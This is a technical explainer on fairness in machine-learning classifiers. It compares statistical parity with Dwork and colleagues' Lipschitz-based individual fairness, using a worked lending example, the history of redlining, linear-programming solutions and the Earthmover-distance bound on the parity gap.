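# Statistical parity and individual fairness in classifiers: learned fair representations and the Lipschitz condition compared

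## Protected groups, proxies and two ideas of fairness

Statistical parity and individual fairness are two standards for judging whether an automated decision rule discriminates. A lending rule satisfies statistical parity if it gives loans to different groups, such as women and men, at the same rate. It satisfies individual fairness if any two applicants who are alike in whatever matters for a loan have about the same chance of getting one. A rule can meet either standard and fail the other. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a workshop report, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) sort most of the field's definitions of fairness into two families, statistical and individual.

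Two papers propose different ways of building these standards into a decision rule. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) start from individual fairness and ask when parity between groups follows from it. (The manuscript is dated November 2011, but later papers usually cite it as 2012.) Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) start from parity in *Learning Fair Representations*, and train a system to re-encode people's data so that the new version hides which group they belong to. Cynthia Dwork, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel worked on both papers.

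### Classifiers, scores and chances

A classifier uses facts about a person, such as income and payment history, to predict something the decision-maker doesn't yet know, such as whether that person would repay a loan. Many classifiers first compute a score, ideally the probability of repayment given those facts, and then accept everyone whose score is above a threshold.

*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), explains that the right threshold depends on the cost of mistakes. If a bad loan loses as much as a good loan earns, the lender should accept anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds one half. The chapter's credit example assumes that a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. If a good loan earns 1 unit, lending to someone who repays with probability r earns r − 6(1 − r) on average, so the lender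 should accept only when r is above 6/7, or about 86%.

A hard threshold gives two nearly identical people opposite outcomes if they fall on opposite sides of it. Dwork and colleagues therefore use randomized classifiers, which assign each person a probability for every possible outcome and then draw the outcome from those probabilities. One applicant might get a 70% chance of a loan and a slightly weaker applicant 68%. Treatment can then change gradually, and we can measure how similarly two people are treated by how close their probabilities are.

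The measure of closeness in most of what follows is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For distributions P and Q over a list of outcomes a, it equals half the sum of the differences:

$$D_{tv}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|$$

With only two outcomes, loan or no loan, the total variation distance is the difference between the two groups' chances of a loan. Chances of 70% and 50% give ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The formula is more useful when there are more outcomes. Suppose a lender can offer a cheap loan, offer an expensive loan or refuse, and one group gets these outcomes at rates of 10%, 50% and 40% while another gets them at 40%, 20% and 40%. The refusal rates are equal, but the distance is 0.3 because the lender is steering the first group towards the expensive loan. Concern about this kind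 of steering prompted the paper by Dwork and colleagues, who cite a 2010 newspaper report about a credit card company that used web-tracking data to choose which cards to show to first-time visitors.

### A lending example

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not discriminate. Law and politics determine which characteristics count. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for instance, lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Below, S stands for the protected group and T for the rest of the population.

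Dwork and colleagues illustrate the conflict between their two standards with a population in which S is a small minority and most of S has low credit scores. In their version a lender chooses between a better and a worse loan advertisement. The version here keeps their proportions, puts round numbers on them and makes the choice a plain one between lending and refusing. There are 1,000 applicants:

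| | Low score | High score | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| T | 90 | 810 | 900 | 90% |

For simplicity, this example assumes that every high scorer would repay and no low scorer would, which gives the last column. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome the classifier tries to predict, here the share who would repay. No real score is this accurate, and the gap between 10% and 90% is larger than most lenders will see, but the pattern is realistic. *Classification* reports Federal Reserve data from 2003 on 174,047 people, in which the distribution of credit scores depended strongly on racial group.

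### Statistical parity

To state parity exactly, average the outcome probabilities over all members of S and call the result μ_S; do the same for T to get μ_T. In the definition that Dwork and colleagues use, a classifier satisfies statistical parity up to a tolerance ε if

$$D_{tv}(\mu_S,\mu_T) \le \varepsilon$$

When ε = 0, both groups receive each outcome at the same rate. If the only outcomes are a loan and a refusal, the left-hand side is the parity gap, the difference between the rates at which the two groups receive loans.

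Exact parity also means that knowing an applicant's outcome does not help predict their group. If S makes up 10% of applicants, it also makes up 10% of borrowers and 10% of those whom the lender turns away. Dwork and colleagues claim that a version of this holds for positive tolerances too, with the same bound ε, but that claim is too strong. Suppose a lender makes only two loans among the 1,000 applicants, both to members of S. The loan rates are 2% and 0%, so parity holds up to ε = 0.02, yet every borrower belongs to S. When the outcome is rare, even a small tolerance therefore guarantees little. Some versions of parity compare the two rates by their ratio, which would rule out this case. *Classification* mentions an argument that links a ratio of at least 0.8 to the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law.

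Checking statistical parity requires only the decisions and the group labels. This makes it practical for lenders, who never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as a main reason for the measure's popularity with practitioners. They show that a test the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights prescribes for profiling is equivalent to statistical parity. The test checks whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. But because statistical parity doesn't use repayment data, it can't detect differences in base rates, meaning the share of each group that would repay.

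### Why ignoring the attribute does not give parity

Keeping the protected attribute away from the classifier is the obvious remedy for discrimination, but it does not ensure statistical parity. A rule that does not use the attribute is group-blind, and one that does is group-aware. In the lending example, the group-blind rule "lend to high scorers" accepts 10 of the 100 people in S (10%) and 810 of the 900 in T (90%), a parity gap of 80 percentage points. Better prediction would not help, because everyone the rule accepts would repay and everyone it refuses would default. The gap comes from the groups' different base rates, which the score reflects.

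The score reveals people's group only to a degree. S makes up 10% of the whole population, but 50% of low scorers and about 1.2% of high scorers. Yet guessing each applicant's group from the score is at most 90% accurate, and guessing "T" for everybody is just as accurate. So a group-blind rule can produce a very large gap using a feature that is nearly useless for identifying individual members of S, as long as the feature correlates with membership.

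Other features often reveal a person's protected attribute. A proxy, or redundant encoding, is a feature or combination of features from which someone can infer that attribute. Each feature in a combination may reveal little. For example, suppose two groups are equal in size, and the features are independent and follow a bell curve within each group, with the group averages only 0.2 standard deviations apart. One such feature allows a correct guess about someone's group about 54% of the time. Adding up n features increases the distance between the group averages in proportion to n, but increases the spread only in proportion to the square root of n, so guesses are correct about 84% of the time with a hundred features and 98% with four hundred. A browsing history easily contains that many weak clues, though real clues overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly.

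Deleting a protected attribute from the data achieves little if the remaining features are rich enough. *Classification* explains that training will then find a redundant encoding of the attribute in those features and produce essentially the same classifier. This can happen without anyone intending it. The same chapter notes that software can predict gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy, and few people choosing features for a medical model would have thought to worry about that. Zemel and colleagues also argue that hiding the attribute is not enough, because past bias in the training data carries over into the decisions and many other attributes correlate with the hidden one.

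### Redlining

The best-known proxy is an address. Redlining is the practice of denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for it. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023), the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, redlined from its first year, 1934, until the 1960s. Its staff considered no loan sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might move. In its 1938 manual, the agency warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". The Fair Housing Act outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968.

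The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) shut out Black borrowers, although popular accounts usually blame the colour-coded maps of a different agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) summarises research by Fishback, Rose and colleagues on more than 16,000 loans from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. They found that the HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it began drawing the maps, and that it lent to Black borrowers roughly in proportion to their share of homeowners. In Baltimore, between 1935 and 1940, only 25 Black households in the data received FHA-insured loans, compared with hundreds that borrowed from the HOLC.

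The FHA chose its proxy with race openly in mind, whereas a modern classifier may use postcodes simply because they improve its predictions. American credit law now treats these two situations very differently. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, stopped recognising "disparate impact" under that Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). Disparate impact is liability for a neutral-looking practice that has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Lenders who adopt neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected attribute still face claims of intentional discrimination, and liability under the Fair Housing Act has not changed, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The National Urban League and a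 Massachusetts association of community developers have sued over the Bureau's change, as Rouzer (2026) announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, on behalf of one of the organisations representing them.

Dwork and colleagues list redlining among the practices a fair classifier should rule out, along with the more general practice of cutting off any segment of the population in which S is over-represented, even if S is not a majority there. The low scorers in the lending example are such a segment, since half of them belong to S, compared with a tenth of all applicants. Judged by these proportions alone, refusing low scorers looks the same as refusing a neighbourhood. The difference, if there is one, is that a credit score is supposed to bear on whether someone will repay, while an address mostly is not. The definition of statistical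 parity does not account for that difference.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness is the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should be treated similarly. Two applicants with the same prospects of repaying are similar for lending even if they live on opposite sides of town, so a lender should not give one a loan and refuse the other because of the address. Dwork and colleagues turn the principle into a formal rule, the Lipschitz condition. It says that the difference between any two people's outcome probabilities can be no greater than the distance between those people, where distance measures how much they differ for the task.

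If the score is the right measure of similarity in the lending example, "lend to high scorers" is individually fair, because people with the same score get the same answer whichever group they belong to. But the rule misses parity by 80 points. A rule can also achieve parity without being individually fair. Suppose a lender accepts all 810 high scorers in T, accepts the 90 low scorers in S and refuses the 10 high scorers in S. Both groups receive loans at a rate of 90%, so parity is exact, but the lender has refused the only members of S who would have repaid. Chouldechova and Roth point out as a general weakness that a statistical definition gives a guarantee only for the average member of a group, so no particular person can claim anything under it. Individual definitions constrain how particular pairs of people are treated, but somebody must first decide who is similar to whom, which the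 two researchers regard as a hard fairness problem in its own right.

It is easy to meet both standards if the decisions don't have to be useful. A lottery that gives all 1,000 applicants the same chance of a loan treats everybody alike and has no parity gap, but it ignores everything the lender knows about who will repay. The methods in both papers are meant to produce decisions that still serve their purpose, so they have to be compared on what must be true of the data and the task for each to deliver parity.

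## The Lipschitz condition: similar people get similar outcomes

Dwork and colleagues see some value in statistical parity because it neutralises proxies. But a decision-maker can satisfy it and still treat individuals in ways that almost anyone would call unfair. Dwork and colleagues give three examples, then propose a rule that constrains how every pair of people is treated instead of constraining group averages.

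### Three objections to parity

They call their first example "reduced utility". Suppose the most talented students in S go into engineering and the less talented ones into finance, while in T it is the other way round. An organisation wants talented people but knows only the customs of T, so it recruits people with a finance background. If half of each group chose finance, the organisation can hire from both groups at the same rate and still get the best of T but the weaker half of S.

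The organisation goes wrong without meaning any harm, because it ignores group membership and a finance background is evidence of different things in the two groups. This is why the paper's title includes the word "awareness": whoever judges similarity may need to know which group each person comes from. A strong engineer from S and a strong financier from T are similar for this job, even though their records look different. Some later summaries omit this point. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still counts similar treatment of similar people among the most widely adopted definitions of individual fairness, but it explains similarity as closeness in people's non-sensitive attributes. That would match the strong engineer from S with engineers from T instead of with T's strong financiers.

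The second example is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A firm that is hostile to S could hire from both groups at the same rate but deliberately pick unqualified people from S. When they perform badly, the firm can use their record to justify discriminating later. Dwork and colleagues also describe a milder version that apparently happens in practice. Some firms know that auditors count their interviews with minority candidates, so they interview enough of them but take less care to invite the strongest. Duke University's lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) have a similar example, in which a college admits the top half of its male applicants by test score and a random half of the women.

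This can also happen without ill will. *Classification* notes that a company that has mostly hired from one group will understand that group better, or have more training data on it, so its choices within the other group are closer to guesswork. The chapter compares this with the "glass cliff", where struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives, and white men are likely to replace them if the firm then does badly.

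The third example, subset targeting, works because parity for S as a whole does not guarantee parity for subsets of S. An advertiser could show an ad to the members of S most likely to want the product and the members of T least likely to. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the advertiser reaches 10% of each, so exposure satisfies parity. If 30% of the viewers in S click and only 1% of those in T do, then about 97% of the clicks come from S, and a click is strong evidence that the viewer belongs to S.

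These examples show that parity is not sufficient for fairness, but they don't show that every group standard fails. *Classification* responds to the careless-hiring problem with a different group standard, which compares error rates. Applied to lending, it requires the lender to accept the same share of good borrowers in both groups, and the same share of bad ones. This prevents the lender from selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. But checking it requires data on who would have repaid, and the standard still doesn't protect subsets of each group. Dwork and colleagues compare individuals instead of group averages.

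### Practices the condition should block

An appendix to Dwork and colleagues' paper, titled "Catalog of Evils", lists six practices that a fair classifier should prevent. The most obvious is explicit discrimination, where the decision-maker checks whether someone belongs to S and gives members a worse outcome. Discriminating through a proxy is a separate entry. For example, deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely doesn't hide that a man is gay. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Jernigan and Mistree predicted this from the sexual preferences of a man's male friends. The list also includes the self-fulfilling prophecy, redlining, and the wider practice of cutting off any segment of the population in which S is over-represented.

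The last entry, reverse tokenism, is less familiar. A bank deliberately refuses a loan to one very good applicant from T. Whenever someone complains that the bank refused them because they belong to S, it can point to this obviously better applicant, whom it also refused.

Individual fairness forbids most of these practices because they give similar people very different prospects. A qualified member of S can't get a loan while a similar member of T can, which is unfair whether the bank used a sex field, a browsing history or a postcode. The token customer is also treated unfairly, because other strong applicants in T got loans and he or she didn't.

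Cutting off a segment is harder to prevent. If the people in it really are far from everyone else for the task, as low scorers may be for lending, the bank can reject them all, whatever the share of members of S among them. Dwork and colleagues concede this and offer a separate method for groups that differ greatly.

### The condition

Let V be the set of people and A the set of possible outcomes. A randomized classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution over A, written Mx. The similarity metric d gives every pair of people a distance d(x, y), which is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 between a person and themselves. The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people x and y,

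$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x,y)$$

where D measures the difference between two distributions over outcomes. The metric depends on the task, so two people can be close for a loan and far apart for a nursing job. Dwork and colleagues assume that someone supplies it, and they regard justifying that assumption as one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

The condition rules out sharp cutoffs between similar people. Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 100 and each point of difference adds 0.02 to the distance. The rule "lend above 60" breaks the condition, because applicants with scores of 60 and 61 are 0.02 apart but their chances of a loan are 0 and 1. With total variation distance as D, the chance of a loan can rise by at most two percentage points for each point of score. The steepest rule allowed therefore takes 50 points to go from certain refusal to certain acceptance, for example from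 35 to 85.

The inequality limits how differently two people can be treated, but it never requires treating them differently. A lottery with the same odds for everyone satisfies it under any metric. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), which applies the condition to language models answering medical questions, also requires different predictions for dissimilar question-and-answer pairs, which doesn't follow from the Lipschitz condition. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, the only reason to treat dissimilar people differently is the decision-maker's own interest in good decisions.

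In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) describe the Lipschitz condition as still the standard way to formalize individual fairness. They object that it can be too strict in practice, since a few awkward pairs of people may force large changes to an otherwise acceptable predictor. Their alternative compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. But a person with a predicted chance of 50%, between two equally similar neighbours at 30% and 70%, matches that average exactly despite differing from each neighbour by 20 percentage points. Zhao and Ng acknowledge that deviations can cancel like this, and present their score as a relaxation that helps to find people with anomalous predictions. The relaxation lacks the Lipschitz condition's guarantee for each pair, which would let the person at 50% object to the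 neighbour's 70%.

### Two measures of different treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. One is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, so whoever designs the metric has to use the same scale. A distance of 0.1 between two people means their chances of any outcome may differ by up to ten percentage points, and a distance of 1 or more means the classifier can treat them completely differently.

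Total variation is a poor measure for rare outcomes. Suppose a tax office investigates one person with a probability of 0.1% and another with a probability of 5%. The difference is 4.9 points, which is permissible at a distance of 0.05, even though the second person is fifty times as likely to face an investigation. The other choice for D compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$D_\infty(P,Q)=\max_{a\in A}\ \ln\max\left(\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}\right)$$

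For the two taxpayers this gives ln 50, or about 3.9, so the tax office could treat them this way only if the distance between them under the metric were at least that large. At a distance of 0.1, no outcome may now be more than about 1.105 times as likely for one person as for the other. At a distance of 3, the limit is about 20 times. The scale has no upper end, and people count as similar when the distance between them is well below 1 and dissimilar when it is well above 1.

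With D∞, if one person has no chance of some outcome, nobody at a finite distance from them may have any chance of it, because the ratio of their probabilities would be infinite. A lender therefore can't accept some people for certain and refuse others for certain, however large the finite distance between them. D∞ is never smaller than the total variation distance, so any classifier that satisfies the condition with D∞ also satisfies it with total variation under the same metric.

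### Data owner and vendor

Dwork and colleagues, who had online advertising in mind, separate the data owner from the vendors who want to use the data. The data owner, for example an advertising network, is trustworthy, holds people's data and enforces fairness. A vendor, for example a bank that advertises loans, wants to make decisions and may be careless or hostile. The vendor supplies a loss function L(x, a), which gives the vendor's loss when person x is assigned outcome a. The owner then chooses the classifier, draws an outcome for each person and passes only the outcome to the vendor.

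The vendor can do anything it likes with that outcome, and the guarantee survives. Suppose it applies some further rule f, possibly random, that turns each outcome in A into an action. Take any set of actions E, and let g(a) be the probability that f turns a into an action in E. For two people with outcome distributions P and Q, the chances of ending up in E differ by

$$\sum_a g(a)\,\bigl(P(a)-Q(a)\bigr)\ \le \sum_{a:\,P(a)>Q(a)}\bigl(P(a)-Q(a)\bigr)=D_{tv}(P,Q)$$

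The inequality holds because g(a) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when g is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere. Even then, the sum is at most d(x, y), as before. A similar argument works for D∞. The new probabilities are weighted sums of the old ones, with the same weights for both people, so the largest ratio between them can't increase.

This argument assumes that f depends only on the outcome. A vendor who can also see the applicant's name or address could treat two people with the same outcome differently. The guarantee also covers only one classifier at a time. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that several classifiers can each be fair and still form an unfair system.

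Their main example is a web page with room for one ad. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, so the employer's classifier bids for each with probability 0.8. A grocery service bids for one of them with probability 0.7 and for the other with probability 0.1, which is fair because they differ as grocery customers. If the grocery service wins whenever both advertisers bid, the two people see the job ad with probabilities of 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, even though their distance for the job is zero. The problem disappears if the page first picks one of the two advertisers at random, without looking at the person, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this procedure is fair in general, though it sometimes leaves the space empty.

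Small differences can also accumulate across decisions. Suppose two students at a distance of 0.1 both apply to ten colleges, and every college gives one of them a 10% chance of admission and the other no chance. Each college satisfies the condition. But students mostly care about getting in somewhere, and if the colleges decide independently, the first student has a 65% chance of that and the second has none.

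### The fairness linear program

The data owner's task is to find the classifier with the lowest expected loss for the vendor among all those that satisfy the condition. Writing μ_x for the distribution Mx, this is

$$\min_{\{\mu_x\}}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\sum_{a\in A}\mu_x(a)\,L(x,a)$$

subject to

$$D(\mu_x,\mu_y)\le d(x,y)\ \text{ for all }x,y\in V,\qquad \mu_x(a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{a\in A}\mu_x(a)=1$$

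The unknowns are the probabilities μ_x(a), and the objective is linear in them. The constraints can be made linear too. With D∞, the condition is μ_x(a) ≤ e^{d(x,y)} μ_y(a) for every outcome a and every ordered pair of people (x, y). With total variation, extra variables can replace the absolute values. The problem is therefore a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can solve in time polynomial in its size. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same outcome probabilities satisfies every constraint.

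The size can still be a problem. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, and a million applicants form about 500 billion.

The vendor influences the result only through the loss function L. Even if the vendor chooses a malicious one, the owner will still return a classifier that satisfies the condition. One party can therefore argue about what fairness requires and set the metric, while another decides what it wants from the decisions. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) names this modularity as a large part of the framework's appeal. Anyone who has the metric can also audit a classifier by checking its probabilities against the inequality for each pair of people, even if the metric draws on data that the classifier never had.

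### Solving it for the lender

The lending example has 180 low scorers, who would all default, and 820 high scorers, who would all repay. Suppose the metric sets the distance between two people to 0 if they have the same score level and 0.1 otherwise, and D is total variation. The lender loses 1 for each low scorer it accepts or high scorer it refuses.

People at distance 0 must have the same chances, so the thousand unknown probabilities reduce to two. Let l be the chance of a loan for low scorers and h the chance for high scorers. The program becomes

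$$\min\ 180\,l+820\,(1-h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |h-l|\le 0.1,\quad 0\le l,h\le 1$$

Without the constraint, the lender would choose l = 0 and h = 1 and lose nothing. With it, h can be at most 0.1 above l, so the lender sets h = l + 0.1. Raising both chances by one percentage point adds 1.8 to the expected loss from bad loans and reduces the expected loss from refusing good loans by 8.2, so the lender raises them until h reaches 1. The lender therefore always accepts high scorers and accepts low scorers with probability 0.9, at an expected loss of 180 × 0.9 = 162.

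The constraint keeps the lender far from its ideal rule here because the metric places low and high scorers close together, even though the score predicts repayment perfectly in this example. A metric that put them at distance 1 would allow the ideal rule.

The answer also depends heavily on the loss function. The earlier credit example assumed that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. With that ratio, raising both chances by one percentage point costs 10.8 and still saves only 8.2, so the lender lowers both chances instead. It refuses all low scorers and gives high scorers a 10% chance, turning away 738 good borrowers on average. The metric and the condition haven't changed. They limit how differently the lender may treat people, but let it approve or refuse nearly everyone.

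With costs equal again, the next table shows how the solution for each choice of D changes with the distance between the two score levels.

| Distance | Chance of a loan, low / high (total variation) | Loss | Chance of a loan, low / high (D∞) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% / 100% | 162 | 100% / 100% | 180 |
| 0.5 | 50% / 100% | 90 | 100% / 100% | 180 |
| 1 | 0% / 100% | 0 | 100% / 100% | 180 |
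| 2 | 0% / 100% | 0 | 12% / 88% | 119 |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 0 | 5% / 95% | 47 |

With D∞, the lender minimizes its loss by accepting everyone until the distance reaches about 1.5. If it never refuses high scorers, it cannot refuse low scorers either, and giving high scorers even a small chance of refusal adds too much loss because there are so many of them. Beyond that distance, the loss is 1000/(1 + e^d), which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. A metric designed for total variation would therefore give very different results with D∞.

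### Fair chances and actual decisions

The lender's solution is a lottery for low scorers, and a short proof in the Duke University slides shows why lotteries are hard to avoid in this framework. A classifier without randomness gives any two people either the same outcome, with a total variation distance of 0, or different outcomes, with a distance of 1. If all distances in the metric are below 1, the Lipschitz condition rules out different outcomes, so everyone must get the same one.

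The guarantee therefore applies to people's chances before the draw. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, any two low scorers have an 18% chance of getting different answers, even though they are identical for the task. The one who is refused may not be satisfied with having had the same 90% chance.

The lender could instead make a single draw for everyone. It picks one random number between 0 and 1 and accepts every applicant whose chance of a loan is above it. Two people then get different answers only if the number falls between their chances, which happens with probability at most d(x, y), so identical applicants always get the same answer. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, show that this preserves individual fairness as well as any method can, but that the decisions as a whole may be far from what the original classifier would produce.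 In the lending example, separate draws give loans to about 162 low scorers, usually give or take eight or so, while a single draw gives loans to all 180 low scorers or to none. For certain kinds of metric, Wu and colleagues found a compromise that comes close to the intended totals and keeps the fairness guarantee up to a constant factor.

### The link to differential privacy

The Lipschitz condition has the same mathematical form as differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from a database without exposing the people in it. Cynthia Dwork helped create that standard some years before the fairness paper. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number that the publisher chooses. If we treat each possible database as a single "person" and define the distance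 between two databases as ε times the number of people who are in one but not the other, differential privacy is exactly the Lipschitz condition with D∞.

In the same analogy, the published result corresponds to the outcome, and the analyst who wants accurate statistics corresponds to the vendor. However, privacy uses one fixed measure of how far apart two databases are, while fairness allows any distance that suits the task. Privacy researchers have also studied a general version that allows other distances, called metric privacy. *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) defines it by the same inequality.

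Dwork and colleagues borrow a tool from privacy research, the exponential mechanism, which avoids solving the linear program. It assigns each person x a stand-in y from the same population, and the owner then tells the vendor to treat x as if they were y. The chance of picking each stand-in falls exponentially with its distance:

$$\Pr(x\to y)=\frac{e^{-d(x,y)/2}}{\sum_{z\in V}e^{-d(x,z)/2}}$$

Dwork and colleagues leave out the division by 2 and state that the mechanism satisfies the condition with D∞. That isn't quite right, because the denominator changes from one person to another, as well as the numerator. Suppose one person, x, is at distance 1 from a hundred others who are identical for the task. Without the 2, x has a 2.65% chance of getting x as the stand-in, while each of the others has a 0.37% chance. The ratio is about 7.2, but the condition allows at most e, about 2.7. Boedihardjo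 and colleagues include the 2, which fixes the problem and changes the later results only by constants.

Since further processing is harmless, the vendor can apply any rule to the stand-ins. The natural measure of loss is the average distance between people and their stand-ins, because the vendor can learn little about a person from a distant stand-in.

### How the loss grows with dimension

Whether the average distance stays small depends on how quickly the number of people grows with distance from x. Each distant person is unlikely to be chosen as a stand-in, but if there are enough of them, one probably will be. Dwork and colleagues measure this growth with the doubling dimension. A ball is the set of everyone within a given distance of some person, and the doubling dimension is the smallest number k such that 2^k balls of radius R/2 can always cover a ball of radius R. On a line, two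 intervals of half the length cover any interval, so k is 1. In a plane, covering a disc takes seven discs of half the radius, so k is about 2.8. In ordinary spaces, k grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which here are the separate ways people can differ for the task.

If the doubling dimension is bounded and no two people are too close together, the average loss stays below a constant, however large the population is. This is because the number of people within distance r grows like a power of r, while the chance of choosing any one of them shrinks exponentially with r. If some people are closer together than the theorem allows, the owner can first replace each person with a nearby representative, which slightly increases the loss and slightly weakens fairness. Databases in privacy research don't have a small doubling dimension, so the result is more useful for fairness than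 for privacy.

The constant can be very large, though, because in the proof by Dwork and colleagues it grows at least exponentially with k. They asked whether anyone could improve on that. They also proved that for every k of at least 2, there are populations with a doubling dimension proportional to k in which every classifier that satisfies the condition with D∞ has an average loss at least proportional to k.

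The argument for this uses populations that Dwork and colleagues construct, in which about 4^k people lie within distance k of x and more than k/2 from each other. If the loss were small, most of these people would usually get a stand-in from their own neighbourhood. Under the Lipschitz condition, x would then have a chance of at least about e^{-k}/2 of getting a stand-in from each of those neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods don't overlap, so these chances add up to roughly (4/e)^k, apart from a constant factor. For large k the total is more than 1, which is impossible, so the loss can't be small.

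Boedihardjo and colleagues have since shown that linear growth is also achievable in an important case. If the population fills a ball in a k-dimensional space with an ordinary notion of length, the best possible loss is proportional to k until it reaches the size of the ball. At that point, the owner could do about as well by giving everyone the same stand-in. Their guarantee covers the worst-off person, while Dwork and colleagues average over everybody, so it is stronger for this kind of population.

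If people are spread evenly through k dimensions and we ignore the edges of the population, the exponential mechanism picks stand-ins at an average distance of 2k. For a one-dimensional credit score, that distance is 2, and D∞ allows the chances of two people that far apart to differ by a factor of about 7. With ten independent dimensions, the average distance is 20 and the factor is nearly 500 million. A stand-in that far away carries almost no information about the applicant, so a lender who wants to use ten separate facts about people would need a metric that puts people much further apart.

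## When the Lipschitz condition gives statistical parity

The Lipschitz condition doesn't depend on groups, so a classifier that satisfies it may or may not treat S and T alike on average. In the lending example, the condition allows the rule "lend to high scorers", with its 80-point gap, if the two score levels are at distance 1. At distance 0.1 it forbids that rule, and the gap has to be much smaller. Dwork and colleagues found a formula for the largest gap possible under the condition. The formula uses only the metric and how each group is spread out under it, so the data owner can calculate this gap before any vendor is involved.

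### The Earthmover distance

Picture each group as a pile of earth with a total mass of 1, shared equally among its members. A transport plan reshapes the pile for S into the pile for T. It specifies how much mass h(x, y) moves from person x to person y, and its cost is the mass moved multiplied by the distance it travels. The Earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$d_{EM}(S,T)=\min_{h\ge 0}\ \sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,d(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y h(x,y)=S(x),\quad \sum_x h(x,y)=T(y)$$

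Here S(x) is the share of S's mass that starts at x, and T(y) is the share of T's mass that must end at y. Many authors call the same quantity the Wasserstein distance.

In the lending example, 90% of S and 10% of T have low scores. To turn the distribution of S into that of T, a tenth of the mass can stay among the low scorers and another tenth among the high scorers. The other 80% must move from low to high, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8 times the distance between the score levels. That is 0.08 if the levels are 0.1 apart and 0.8 if they are 1 apart.

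The calculation is just as easy for a finer score in which each point adds 0.02 to the distance. If T's scores have the same distribution as S's but shifted up five points, the mass has to move five points on average, so the Earthmover distance is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

### The theorem and its proof

Dwork and colleagues prove that when total variation measures differences in treatment and d obeys the triangle inequality, the parity gap of any classifier satisfying the Lipschitz condition is at most d_EM(S, T). The triangle inequality means that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. If no two people are more than 1 apart under d, the largest parity gap among these classifiers is exactly d_EM(S, T).

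The upper bound follows from pairing members of S with members of T. Any transport plan is also a recipe for drawing a random pair (X, Y), where the probability of drawing x and y is h(x, y). X is then a uniformly random member of S, and Y a uniformly random member of T. If p(x) is the chance that x gets a loan, the difference between the groups' loan rates is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(X)]-\mathbb{E}[p(Y)]=\mathbb{E}[p(X)-p(Y)]\le\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)]$$

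The right-hand side is the cost of the plan. The inequality holds for every plan, including the lowest-cost one. It also covers classifiers with more than two outcomes. In that case, p(x) is the chance that x receives one of the outcomes that S gets more often than T, and the left-hand side becomes the total variation distance between the two groups' outcome distributions.

For the converse, we need a classifier whose gap is as large as the bound allows. We can find the classifier with the largest gap by solving a linear program, in which we choose the chances p(x) to maximize the difference between the groups' averages, subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair and 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1. When no distance exceeds 1, we can drop the upper limit on p. Subtracting the same amount from everybody's chance leaves the gap unchanged, so we can assume the lowest chance is 0, and the Lipschitz condition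 then keeps every other chance at or below 1.

Every linear program that maximizes a quantity has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. The dual here has one variable for each constraint on a pair of people, and these variables are the amounts of mass h(x, y) moved in a transport plan. The worst gap therefore equals the smallest total of mass times distance that any transport plan can achieve.

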